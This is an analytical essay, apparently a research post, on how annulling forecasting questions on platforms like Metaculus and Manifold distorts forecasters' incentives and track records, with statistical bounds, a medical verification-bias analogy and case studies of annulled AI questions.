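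Readers who have an estimate of the chance of annulment can work out a range for the probability of the event they care about. If the forecast is *p* and the chance of annulment is *a*, the question resolves Yes with probability *p*(1 − *a*). The event may also have happened in some, all or none of the annulled cases, so its probability lies between *p*(1 − *a*) and *p*(1 − *a*) + *a*. For the flight question, that range is 40% to 60%. With a 2% chance of annulment, a forecast of 50% would give a range of 49% to 51%, which is narrow enough to ignore.

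Conditional pairs on Metaculus involve the same calculation but rarely mislead anyone, because the condition is part of the question. Forecasts on the flight question are also conditional, since they assume the platform won't annul it, but that condition isn't written anywhere on the page.

### When No is no longer possible

If a question will be annulled unless it resolves Yes, the best forecast is 100%, even if the chance of Yes is tiny. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes such questions as having imbalanced outcomes. One example was whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023, through causes such as hacking, scams or incorrect resolutions. A credible news report could have settled it as Yes. To establish No, the administrators would have had to investigate the whole industry, or assume that nothing had happened because they hadn't read about it, so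 they annulled the question. Metaculus worries that savvy users will learn the pattern and raise their forecasts on similar questions, though it doesn't say how many users do this.

A question can also become imbalanced after it opens. Suppose the browsing agent appears in September, and everyone expects the platform to annul the flight question in December unless an airline releases a plug-in first. The question can then no longer resolve No, so even if there is only a 10% chance of a plug-in by December, the best forecast jumps to 99.9%, the highest that Metaculus accepts. A reader following the graph would think that an airline plug-in had suddenly become much more likely.

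Metaculus faced this situation with a question on whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Reports from February left it unclear whether that many had already entered. If the question had stayed open, later events could have produced a clear Yes, but a No was no longer possible because of the doubt about February. The administrators therefore resolved it as Ambiguous before the year ended.

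Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the same incentive with simulated data. Their "extremist" forecaster has the same information as the ideal one but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. On only the cases with the highest outcomes, about 5% of the total, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. They are concerned with people who judge forecasters only after a disaster, but a platform that scores only Yes outcomes gives forecasters the same reason to exaggerate.

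A partial imbalance can still change the best forecast. Suppose a question asks whether a company has secretly trained a large model. There is a 2% chance that a leak proves it has, an 8% chance that the administrators accept the absence of a leak as a No, and a 90% chance that they annul the question. The best forecast is 2 divided by 10, or 20%, which is ten times the chance that the question resolves Yes.

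Metaculus's policy is to annul questions that cannot resolve No, even after a clear Yes. This completely removes the incentive to forecast 100% only if forecasters are sure that the administrators will follow the policy. If they think a well-documented Yes has a one in ten chance of standing, their best forecast is still 100%, because No remains impossible, but they can expect a smaller reward for it. Metaculus also says that a Yes/No question needs a clear way to resolve to each answer. Writing questions this way avoids the problem and keeps the scores of people who correctly predicted Yes.

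Metaculus guards against a similar distortion when questions resolve early. The question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. If the score covered only the days before resolution, each early forecast would count for more when the answer was Yes. A user could then score better by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus prevents this by giving everyone a score of zero for the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close, so each day carries the same weight whatever the answer.

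### Annulment as a way out of losing

The effects described so far don't require anyone to cheat or bet money, but a market creator who controls the resolution can also cheat by annulling the market when they would lose. In Reeves's aliens example, a creator who does this after buying 1,000 Yes shares at 2 cents each will either gain $980 or get the $20 back. People who bought No at 98 cents can only lose their money or get it back. Once traders suspect this, they will stop buying No, and the price of Yes will rise without any news about aliens.

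The trick also works without money. If a scored platform let users resolve their own questions, which Metaculus does not, someone could annul the questions they had forecast badly and keep their scores on the rest.

Traders can exploit an ambiguity without controlling the resolution, but they need some influence over whoever does. The trader from the Manifold discussion, for example, plans to demand N/A after an unfavourable ruling. Suppose Yes costs 20 cents and this trader sees a 15% chance that the creator will accept the reading that makes the answer Yes. Buying Yes would then lose an average of 5 cents a share. If the trader can get half of the unfavourable rulings changed to N/A, the same bet gains an average of 3.5 cents a share.

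The same tactic works where only scores are at stake. A forecaster who expects a Yes ruling with 70% probability should normally enter 70%. If complaints would turn half of the No rulings into annulments, the best forecast rises to 70 divided by 85, or 82%. Complaints from both sides would cancel out if equally successful. But when most of the crowd has forecast Yes, a No ruling gives more people a reason to complain. Administrators who annulled questions because many people complained would therefore encourage forecasters to move their forecasts further towards the majority view.

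### When the price decides

In a decision market, someone uses the price to make a choice, and that choice determines which questions can resolve. Reeves imagines asking traders whether he would be happy if he bought Apple's virtual-reality headset. He will buy it if the price is encouraging and otherwise resolve the market N/A. A trader who thinks Reeves has only a 10% chance of being happy gains nothing by pushing the price down to 10%, because Reeves then won't buy the headset and everyone gets a refund. If other traders push the price back up and Reeves buys the headset and loves it, the sceptic loses money. Sceptics therefore have little reason to trade, and the price stays too high.

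When the forecast affects the chance of annulment, the earlier derivation no longer applies, and the best forecast isn't the conditional probability. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two candidates has the higher price. An expert knows that candidate B is better and already correctly priced, so trading on B offers no profit. Candidate A's price is wrong and should be 70 cents. The expert corrects it, then pushes B's price below 70 cents so that the manager hires A. The expert profits from correcting A's price and loses nothing on B, because B's market is voided.

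The expert doesn't care who gets the job, but manipulation is profitable because the prices determine which markets become void. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes a more general result by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain types of decision market, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may gain by causing a worse option to win.

None of this requires money or control over the resolution, as long as the decision-maker follows the forecasts. For example, forecasters might be scored on whether an AI model would cause a serious incident if released. If the developer would cancel the release after a high forecast, forecasters who expect an incident can't earn a good score by saying so, because the cancellation would annul the question.

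Choosing partly at random can restore forecasters' incentive to be honest. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) describe a design in which the decision-maker gives every option some chance of selection and divides the score by that chance. If an option has a 5% chance, a forecast about it counts one time in twenty but earns twenty times the usual score, so its expected score is the same as if the option were certain to go ahead. However, the forecaster's largest possible loss is also twenty times as big, and the decision-maker must occasionally choose an option that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking instead about something related that people can observe whatever the decision. The decision-maker can then always pick the option that looks best, but the forecasts are only useful to the extent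 that the proxy is a good guide to the original question.

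## When does dropping annulled questions distort accuracy and calibration?

Even if forecasters never think about annulment, removing annulled questions can change their track records. The size of the change depends on how many questions the platform removes and how much the scores on those questions would have differed from the scores on the rest.

Let *a* be the annulled share of questions, *K* the average score on the questions kept and *A* the average score the annulled questions would have had. The average over all questions is (1 − *a*)*K* + *aA*, so

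*K* − average on all questions = *a* × (*K* − *A*)

Suppose a platform annuls 8% of its questions. The questions it keeps have an average Brier score of 0.15, and the annulled ones would have averaged 0.35. The average across all questions would then have been 0.166, so the published 0.15 is too good by 0.016. That difference is about a sixth of the distance between 0.15 and 0.25, the score anyone can get by answering 50% to every question.

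The equation works for any average, including the share of events that happened. Annulling many questions doesn't distort the average if they would have scored like the rest, but annulling even a few can distort it if forecasters got them badly wrong. A platform knows *a* and *K* but not *A*, because it never scored the annulled questions. Analysts therefore have to make an assumption about *A* or calculate its possible range.

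### Why a question is missing

According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), the popular practice before 1976 was to assume that gaps in data, such as unanswered survey questions, were entirely accidental. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the cause of the gaps. His best-known condition, "missing at random", is looser than it sounds because it lets the chance of a gap depend on things the analyst has observed, but not on the missing values themselves.

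Introductory accounts such as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credit Rubin with dividing missing data into three categories. One of these is "missing completely at random", a phrase his 1976 paper did not use (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013, *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*). The three categories are still useful for thinking about annulment.

Questions are dropped completely at random if their removal is unrelated to their content, the forecasts or the answers. If a database fault deleted every twelfth question, the rest would still be a fair sample, and the average score would change only by chance.

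Whether a question is dropped can also depend on features the platform has recorded, such as its topic. Suppose a platform asks 60 questions about AI benchmarks, with an average Brier score of 0.15, and 40 about AI products, with an average of 0.25. The overall average is 0.19. If the platform annuls half the product questions without regard to their answers, the average on the remaining 80 questions is 0.175. The record looks better only because it contains fewer of the difficult questions. An analyst can correct for this by giving each topic its original weight, which brings the average back to 0.19 (60% of 0.15 plus 40% of 0.25).

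No such repair works when a question's omission depends on its missing outcome. In the flight example, the platform annuls a question only when strict resolution would have made the answer No. The similar questions it kept resolved as a mix of Yes and No, so an analyst who used them to fill in the missing outcomes would wrongly assign Yes to some of the annulled questions.

We can't tell from the remaining questions which of these situations applies. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* notes that Rubin's condition is untestable. The economist Charles Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) explains that this is because the evidence contains no information about the missing values, so it can't contradict an assumption about them. His later paper, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), argues that "missing at random" is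 rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, in which everyone follows the assigned treatment and nobody drops out.

Platforms don't annul questions at random, but some annulments are closer to random than others. If a moderator annuls a question in its first week because its criteria contradict each other, the eventual outcome can hardly have influenced the decision. But if the moderator annuls the flight question in December because of something an AI company released in September, the decision depends directly on how the year turned out.

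A platform that has never annulled a question has a complete record so far, but its rules may still remove questions selectively in the future, so the record alone doesn't settle whether the policy is safe. Seaman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two statisticians disagreed about a data set with no missing values, although the chance of observing a value depended on the value itself. One called the data missing at random because nothing was missing. The other disagreed because of the process that could have produced gaps.

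### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They compare its results with a more reliable check, the gold standard, but this may be expensive or invasive, so doctors often order it only for patients who test positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so researchers have little information on how many men below it have cancer.

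This is verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that the investigators hadn't recognised. In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a method to correct for it. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) demonstrates the method on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 then had coronary angiography, an invasive examination that shows whether the arteries are diseased.

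| Scan result | Disease found | No disease found | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among the patients doctors checked, 200 had the disease, and 195 of those had a positive scan. The scan's sensitivity, the share of cases it detects, therefore appears to be 97.5%. But doctors checked 30% of the patients with positive scans and only 3.5% of those with negative ones, so most of the cases the scan missed would be among people nobody checked.

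Begg and Greenes's method assumes that patients with the same scan result are equally likely to have the disease whether or not doctors checked them. Of the 427 checked patients with positive scans, 45.7% had the disease, which implies about 650 cases among all 1,423 patients with positive scans. Of the 44 checked patients with negative scans, 11.4% had it, which implies about 144 cases among all 1,265 patients with negative scans. The scan would therefore have detected 650 of 794 cases, or 81.9%.

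The corrected figure is fragile because it depends on just five patients who had the disease despite a negative scan. Arifin and Yusof give it a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 93%, and such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, according to the full title of the paper that discusses PSA. The correction also assumes that checked and unchecked patients with the same scan result are alike, which may be wrong. They would differ if a doctor's decision to order angiography depended on the disease itself, for instance through symptoms that nobody recorded. Arifin and Yusof estimate the sensitivity at 71.2% using a model that allows for this.

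In forecasting, the forecast corresponds to the scan, the event to the disease, and an annulled question to a patient whose disease status nobody checked. Calibration corresponds to the share of patients with positive scans who have the disease, because both measure how often a given prediction comes true. Begg and Greenes's correction leaves that share unchanged at 45.7%. Similarly, if a question's chance of annulment depends only on its forecast, annulment does not distort calibration at any forecast level.

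Annulling questions can change the average Brier score even when calibration stays the same. Suppose a platform has 50 questions forecast at 50% and 50 forecast at 90%, all perfectly calibrated. Their average Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, so the overall average is 0.17. If the platform annuls 20 of the questions forecast at 50%, regardless of their answers, the average falls to 0.15. The forecasters appear more accurate only because the remaining questions are less uncertain on average.

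Calibration is no longer protected if something else about a question affects both its chance of annulment and its answer. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the same problem in medicine. Estimates of the share of positive test results that are correct become biased if doctors use information beyond the test result to decide whom to check. When Arifin and Yusof let that decision depend on the disease itself, their estimate rose from 45.7% to 65.5%.

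A patient who never had angiography still either has the disease or doesn't, but an annulled question has no such outcome until someone specifies the rule that would have decided it. A closer comparison is the outcome a patient would have had under a different treatment, which is well defined but can't be observed. Forecasting analysts are often better off than doctors here, because once they choose a rule, they may be able to use the public record to work out the counterfactual resolution, meaning the outcome the question would have had under that rule.

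### One hundred forecasts at 40%

Suppose a platform asks 100 questions, each about whether a particular AI capability will arrive by the end of the year, and the crowd forecasts 40% on every one. By then, 30 capabilities have arrived as the questions described, 20 have arrived in a form the question writers didn't foresee, and 50 haven't arrived. The platform has to decide what to do about those 20 questions.

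| Rule for the 20 questions | Questions scored | Resolved Yes | Observed frequency | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict resolution | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.22 |
| Annulment | 80 | 30 | 37.5% | 0.235 |
| Resolution by intent | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.26 |

Each question that resolves Yes scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and each that resolves No scores 0.4² = 0.16. Under annulment, for example, the average score is (30 × 0.36 + 50 × 0.16) / 80 = 0.235.

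The forecasts are identical in all three rows, but they look too high under strict resolution, too low under resolution by intent, and well calibrated under annulment. If the 80 questions left after annulment were independent and each had a 40% chance of Yes, the observed frequency would typically differ from 40% by about five percentage points through chance alone, so 37.5% is easily compatible with a forecast of 40%. The other two results are each about twice as far from 40% as would be typical by chance.

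Whether annulling these questions improves or worsens the crowd's Brier score depends on which outcome counts as the true one. Under strict resolution, the annulled questions would have scored 0.16, which is better than the 0.235 on the questions kept, so annulling them worsens the crowd's score by 20% of the gap, or 0.015. Under resolution by intent, they would have scored 0.36, so annulling them improves the crowd's score by 0.025.

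A better accuracy score can also accompany worse calibration. Strict resolution produces the best Brier score in the table, even though the forecasts look poorly calibrated under it. The Brier score has two parts, a calibration penalty and an uncertainty term. The penalty is 0.01 whether the observed frequency is 30% or 50%, but the uncertainty term is 0.21 at 30% and 0.25 at 50%, because outcomes that split 30 to 70 are easier to predict than outcomes that split evenly. Under annulment the calibration penalty almost disappears, but the score is 0.235 because an observed frequency of 37.5% leaves more uncertainty than one of 30%.

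The choice of standard depends on what the record is for. If everyone knew in advance that the platform would annul the unforeseen cases, the crowd was right to leave them out of its forecasts, and the record of 80 questions is a fair measure of its performance. Resolution by intent, under which capabilities arrived in half the cases rather than two in five, is more useful for finding out whether forecasters underestimated AI progress. It still doesn't prove that they did, since they may have left out the 20 other arrivals only because the criteria excluded them.

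### Finding the best and worst case

An analyst can calculate a range instead of guessing how the annulled questions would have come out. Manski first proposed this treatment of missing outcomes in 1989. Assuming every missing answer is No gives the lower end of the range, and assuming every one is Yes gives the upper end. For the 100 questions, the observed frequency must lie between 30% and 50%. The range is 20 percentage points wide because 20% of the answers are missing, and for any Yes/No outcome the width equals the percentage missing.

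The Brier score has a range too, because each annulled question would have scored either 0.16 or 0.36. The lowest possible average over all 100 questions is therefore

0.8 × 0.235 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.22

and replacing 0.16 with 0.36 gives the highest, which is 0.26. These are also the scores under strict resolution and resolution by intent, because each of those rules gives all 20 questions the same answer. In a real record, some annulled questions would probably come out Yes and others No under any rule, and the score would fall somewhere inside the range.

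Knowing the forecast makes the range much narrower. Manski's general formula for an average uses the lowest and highest values that each missing item could take. The Brier score of an unknown forecast can be anything from 0 to 1, which would give a range of 0.188 to 0.388. When the forecast *p* is known, only two scores are possible, and they differ by |1 − 2*p*|. This difference is zero for a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecast of 95% scores either 0.0025 or 0.9025, so an annulled question creates far more uncertainty about the record if the crowd was confident than if it was undecided.

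Under a logarithmic score, one confident forecast can make even more difference. Metaculus's Baseline score gives a constant forecast of 99.9% about +100 points if the answer is Yes and almost −900 if it is No. Suppose a forecaster averages +13 on 99 questions and held a 99.9% forecast throughout another question that the platform annulled. If that question had counted, the forecaster's average would have been about +14 with a Yes or +4 with a No.

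The same calculation works for calibration, one forecast level at a time. If a platform has 40 resolved questions forecast at around 90%, and 36 came out Yes, the observed frequency is 90%. Including five annulled questions at the same level would put the frequency anywhere from 80%, if all five were No, to 91%, if all five were Yes. The range extends further down than up because most of the resolved questions are already Yes, so five more would hardly change the frequency, while five Nos would raise the number of misses from four to nine.

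Ranges like these include every logical possibility, however unlikely. The statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of unanswered surveys in 1954, but according to Manski, Cochran later thought it gave values too large to be useful. Manski thinks that if the range is wide, researchers should accept that their data don't support a stronger conclusion. They can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but he proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

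After reading the 20 annulled questions, an analyst might be confident that between a quarter and three quarters of them should count as Yes. This would narrow the range for the overall Brier score from 0.22–0.26 to 0.23–0.25. Assuming that the annulled questions resemble the rest gives a single figure, 0.235, but this is a much stronger assumption. Anyone who quotes a track record as though it covered all the questions a platform asked is implicitly making it.

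Another way to get a single figure is to fill the gaps with the crowd's own forecasts, treating each annulled question as 40% Yes and 60% No. This gives an overall Brier score of 0.236. The method is circular because it assumes that the forecasts on the annulled questions were calibrated, which is one of the things the track record is supposed to test. *Inference with Imputed Data: The Allure of Making Stuff Up* (2022) warns against invented values more generally. They let analysts use their ordinary tools on an apparently complete data set, an attraction the paper calls superficial.

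Comparing groups of questions can sometimes narrow the range with a weaker assumption. In an example from Manski, the survival rates of three clinicians' patients are known only to lie within 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three groups have the same survival rate, it must be between 50% and 60%, where the three ranges overlap.

A platform could do something similar with its administrators. Suppose it divides 200 comparable questions equally between two of them without looking at the content. One annuls 20 questions and resolves 30 as Yes, which gives a range of 30–50% for the frequency of Yes. The other annuls 10 and resolves 43 as Yes, which gives a range of 43–53%. If both groups have the same underlying frequency, it lies between 43% and 50%. The two administrators would have to agree on what counts as Yes, and the platform would need many more than 200 questions, because chance could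 easily make groups of 100 differ by several percentage points.

### Rankings can change when averages don't

Annulment can affect individual forecasters' scores even if it leaves the crowd's average unchanged. Suppose Clara and David both answer ten questions, and the platform annuls one. On the other nine, Clara leads with an average Brier score of 0.19 to David's 0.21. On the annulled question, Clara had forecast 60% and David 20%. If that question had counted and resolved No, David would have had the better average.

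| Treatment of the tenth question | Clara | David | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulled | 0.190 | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| Resolved No | 0.207 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
| Resolved Yes | 0.187 | 0.253 | 0.220 |

If the question would have resolved No, annulling it doesn't change the average of the two but puts Clara ahead instead of David. An analyst who looked only at the group's average would conclude that the annulment made no difference. The average Peer score wouldn't show the change either, because it is always zero.

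To check whether an annulment could have changed a ranking, an analyst needs to score both people on the same answer to the missing question. Suppose Clara had forecast 80% and David 90%. Clara would have scored 0.04 if the answer was Yes and 0.64 if it was No, and David 0.01 or 0.81. Clara would therefore have done worse than David by 0.03 if the answer was Yes and better by 0.17 if it was No. Subtracting one person's range from the other's suggests that she could have done worse by as much as 0.63 or better by as much as 0.77, but those extremes require the question to resolve Yes for one of them and No for the other. Manski warns more generally that subtracting separate ranges usually makes the range of the difference too wide.

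Forecasters' records also have gaps because people choose which questions to answer. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, studied whether good and bad forecasters choose differently. They extended a statistical model that estimates each person's ability from their forecasts to include which questions the person had selected. Good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, and Merkle and colleagues concluded that data on these choices can improve on estimates of ability based on forecasts alone.

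The same annulment rate affects forecasters unequally because they answer different numbers of questions. If a platform annulled 8% of its questions at random, someone who had answered 200 would lose about 16 and would probably keep much the same average. Someone who had answered ten would have a 43% chance of losing none, but each question they lost would be a tenth of their record. Forecasters who specialise in a topic with badly worded questions would lose a larger share. Removing a question doesn't change the scores of people who skipped it, but it can change their ranking by changing other people's scores.

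Surveys of professional economic forecasters show how much such gaps can matter. Bürgi's *How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters* (2023) reports that the 49 contributors to one American survey in 2020 missed, on average, about a quarter of that year's forecasts. The gaps aren't fully random. Researchers have commonly found that most individual forecasters in such surveys are biased, and Bürgi's earlier work attributed this finding mainly to the gaps. He also points out that leaving the gaps empty may implicitly assume that people would have performed about as well on the forecasts they missed.

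Dropping annulled questions involves the same assumption, but the usual remedies for survey gaps don't work here. When an economist skips a survey, the outcome is still known, and Bürgi can estimate the missing forecast from the person's previous answers and the changes in the group's average. After an annulment, the platform has every forecast but no outcome, and more data about how a forecaster behaves won't provide one.

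### Questions that resolve early

A small group of questions can noticeably distort a record if their outcomes all point the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured this in Metaculus's data, although the cause was the timing of resolutions rather than annulment. The bias concerns events that can happen at any time before a deadline, such as natural disasters, deaths and technological milestones. Like the question about a new human on the Moon, a question on whether an AI system will pass a certain test before 2035 can resolve Yes early but usually can't resolve No until the deadline. An analysis of the platform's resolved questions before then will include the milestones that came early and leave out those that are still to come or never will.

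Lehmann uses the example of earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008 for the next 30 years. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 was below 10%. Forecasts for places that haven't had a major earthquake can't be scored as No yet, because one could still happen before 2038. Someone who looked only at the earthquakes that have already happened would think the forecasts were too low.

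Lehmann tested the idea in a simulation with 100,000 independent events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one. Every event had its own deadline, and he checked the forecaster's calibration at ten points in time. At each of the first nine points, the forecasts appeared too low because, among the questions with known outcomes, events had happened more often than predicted. The error disappeared at the tenth point, when every deadline had passed.

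The Metaculus data consisted of all resolved Yes/No questions available in August 2024, with 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events. Lehmann found 35 events that had already happened, though their questions were scheduled to resolve after August 2024. One question asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 events raised the observed frequency of Yes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points (p < 0.01).

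That is a large effect for 1.7% of the events, and the equation for the shift helps to explain it. Lehmann notes that all 35 must have come out Yes, since they could be in the data only if the event had already happened. The gap in the frequency of Yes between them and the other events was therefore as large as possible. If every event counted equally, adding 35 Yeses to the other 1,983 events could raise the overall frequency by at most 1.73 percentage points, even if none of the others had happened. Annulled questions could cause a similar shift if they were equally one-sided, but annulment removes Yeses on some questions and Nos on others. The 20 unforeseen arrivals in the earlier example would count as either, depending on the rule.

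Lehmann's effect can make well-calibrated forecasters appear to underestimate how likely events are, or partly hide the error of forecasters who overestimate it. Analysts can remove the effect by including only questions whose scheduled resolution date has passed, even if this means discarding some that already have an answer. Lehmann says Metaculus adjusts for it in its public track record. He would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year, so that analysts could check past years before the final deadline. Neither solution recovers the outcome of an annulled question, which stays missing after its deadline.

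## Which AI questions were annulled, and what had happened in the world?

On 10 January 2025, Metaculus opened *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), a question about orders placed through "one of these major AI interfaces" before 2026. Metaculus annulled it on 30 January, two days before its scoring date. By then, nearly 1,300 people had made forecasts. According to Metaculus, the last community forecast was 75.1%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 60% to 90%.

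OpenAI released Operator, a browsing agent much like the one in the flight example, on 23 January, a week before the annulment. The release may have prompted the annulment, but only the dates connect the two. The administrators' explanation is unknown for this question and for the nine others discussed below. The causes suggested here are guesses based on dates, wording and outside events, and some are much better supported than others.

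Another possible explanation for the timing is the contest deadline. The question belonged to Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025), a set of 36 questions with a $10,000 prize pool, which Metaculus ran with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Entrants had until 31 January, and a commenter on the blog explained that only the forecast standing on that day would count. If anyone at Metaculus had noticed a fault in the question, they therefore had a reason to deal with it that week. The list of interfaces may have been unclear, or somebody may have pointed out that an AI assistant could already order from Starbucks when the question opened, which would repeat the mistake in the question about Facebook's news feed.

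The median forecast ended at 75%, which is weak evidence that Operator had not plainly settled the question as Yes. If it had, forecasters who were paying attention would have moved close to 100%. The evidence is weak because many entrants in such a contest make one forecast and never update it.

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* that he and Metaculus looked for issues "rigorous enough to judge fairly". Most of the questions met that standard, since Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* counts 32 Yes/No questions with a definite outcome. In a later Astral Codex Ten discussion, a reader whose favourite question was the Starbucks one said its annulment showed how hard it is to include all the necessary "carve-outs and caveats". That reader's opinion would also apply to the Operator question, or to almost any other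 question with faulty wording.

### A coffee order with two answers

How the question would have resolved depends on what counts as ordering through an AI interface. Starbucks already delivered through services such as DoorDash, and OpenAI named DoorDash among the companies it had worked with on Operator. If an order placed by a browsing agent counts, and Operator or a later ChatGPT agent was on the list of interfaces, the question would probably have resolved Yes, perhaps from the first month. Someone could still object that Operator was at first open only to Americans on OpenAI's $200-a-month plan, a small share of "US residents".

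If the criteria had instead required a purchase inside the chat, through a service built for that purpose, there were two candidates, both from just before the deadline. *Welcome to Vibe Ordering, ChatGPT Is Taking Your Order Now*, from PYMNTS, reports that in December 2025 DoorDash launched a shopping app in ChatGPT and Instacart became the first company to let people pay without leaving ChatGPT. But DoorDash's app sold groceries, which are also Instacart's main business. An Instacart customer could presumably have had a bag of Starbucks beans delivered, and someone reading the criteria very literally might accept that, but few people would call it a Starbucks order.

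Starbucks launched its own ChatGPT app on 15 April 2026, fifteen weeks after the deadline. The app helps customers find a drink to suit their mood, according to the company's *A new way to inspire your Starbucks order* (Riedel, 2026), but they can't buy the drink directly through ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). On this narrower reading the answer is therefore No, and the Starbucks app would not have changed it even with a later deadline.

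The coffee question would probably resolve Yes if judged by its intent. It appeared in a general-interest contest, so it was presumably meant to find out whether AI assistants would start running ordinary errands, and browsing agents did. Someone interested in whether shops would open their ordering systems to AI companies would judge 2025 differently, as would the airline executive in the flight example.

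### A research team that never existed

The dates are much more informative in another case. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and its president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. Three days later Microsoft announced that the two men would lead its new research team. *When will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's "advanced AI research team"* (RyanBeck, 2023) asked when this team would release an AI model or add a feature to an existing one. The question opened on 21 November and was due to close on 30 June 2026.

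The question lasted eight days. OpenAI agreed almost at once to take Altman back, and it confirmed his return as chief executive on 29 November, the day Metaculus annulled the question. The team never formed, so the dates alone strongly suggest that the question was annulled because its premise no longer held.

Under strict resolution, the answer is a date after June 2026, because a team that doesn't exist never releases anything. If the author wanted to know when Altman and Brockman would next launch something, resolution by intent gives May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Strict resolution would have rewarded people for predicting the outcome of a boardroom dispute, while resolution by intent would have turned a question about a new team into one about an established company with products nearly ready.

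Annulling this question seems right, and it nearly passes Reeves's test. The question was meant to measure uncertainty about how quickly the Microsoft team would work, and Altman's return to OpenAI had little to do with that. The annulment also isn't evidence that forecasters overestimate or underestimate the speed of AI progress.

### Better than which humans?

The Metaculus question *When will an AI program be better than humans* was about making forecasts on Metaculus itself. It had 185 forecasters and a median date of August 2032 when Metaculus annulled it.

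The title does not specify the opponent. A program could be better than the typical user, the community forecast or the professional forecasters whom Metaculus pays. These standards are very different, because a median of many people's forecasts usually beats most of those people. A program could even beat the typical user just by copying the community forecast. Any question of this kind needs to specify the opponent and whether the program may see the crowd's numbers. Omitting either would be a drafting error, which is only a plausible cause of the annulment.

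How the question would have resolved depends on which human forecasters AI had to beat. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 off-the-shelf AI was approaching the accuracy of Metaculus's community forecast but remained far behind its professionals. AI at that level has probably passed the typical user already, so the strict answer could be a past date for the typical user, a date close to May 2026 for the community forecast or a future date for the professionals. The essay also cites a start-up founder who claimed that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25%. It accepts both claims and treats such profits as the sign that AI has begun to beat human forecasters. On that view, if the question was meant to find out when AI would overtake the best humans, the answer is a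 date no later than May 2026. A sceptic could reply that the founders reported these profits themselves, that trading profits are not Metaculus scores, and that off-the-shelf AI still trailed the professionals.

The August 2032 date may reflect what forecasters believed several years ago, because when Metaculus annuls a question, the last forecast stays on display and nobody can revise it. On a related question, Metaculus shows a 98% chance that an AI system will beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030. It would be odd to expect AI to beat professionals by 2030 but ordinary users only in 2032. The forecasts on the annulled question might be old, or the question might have set a harder condition than winning a single tournament.

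### Benchmarks and sources that stopped giving one answer

*When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance* (Lawrence, 2023) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with a handful of solved examples in the prompt ("few-shot"). The question opened four days after GPT-4's release and drew 64 forecasters. Metaculus annulled it in September 2025. The crowd's median date was 26 May 2025, so at least half of the crowd's probability was on dates before the annulment.

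The difficulty is that GPT-4 didn't have one MMLU score. ChinaTalk's *Is the Hottest Model in China Any Good?* describes a claim by the Chinese company SenseTime that its SenseChat V5 model had overtaken GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4:

- SenseTime reported 84.76 for its own model and 83.61 for GPT-4 Turbo, which puts the Chinese model ahead by 1.15 points.
- OpenAI's technical report gives GPT-4 a score of 86.4, which puts the Chinese model behind by 1.64 points.

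SenseTime told ChinaTalk that it had used a public set of evaluation code, under which GPT-4 Turbo did score 83.61. ChinaTalk saw no reason to suspect fraud and attributed the gap to test conditions. A resolver who accepted SenseTime's comparison could have dated the event to spring 2024, while one who required 86.4 would have waited until about December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 87.1 for the base version of its V3 model. Either way, the capability arrived well before the annulment, in roughly the form the question described. Judging by the question's intent gives much the same range of dates. The crowd's forecast would have been five to thirteen months too late.

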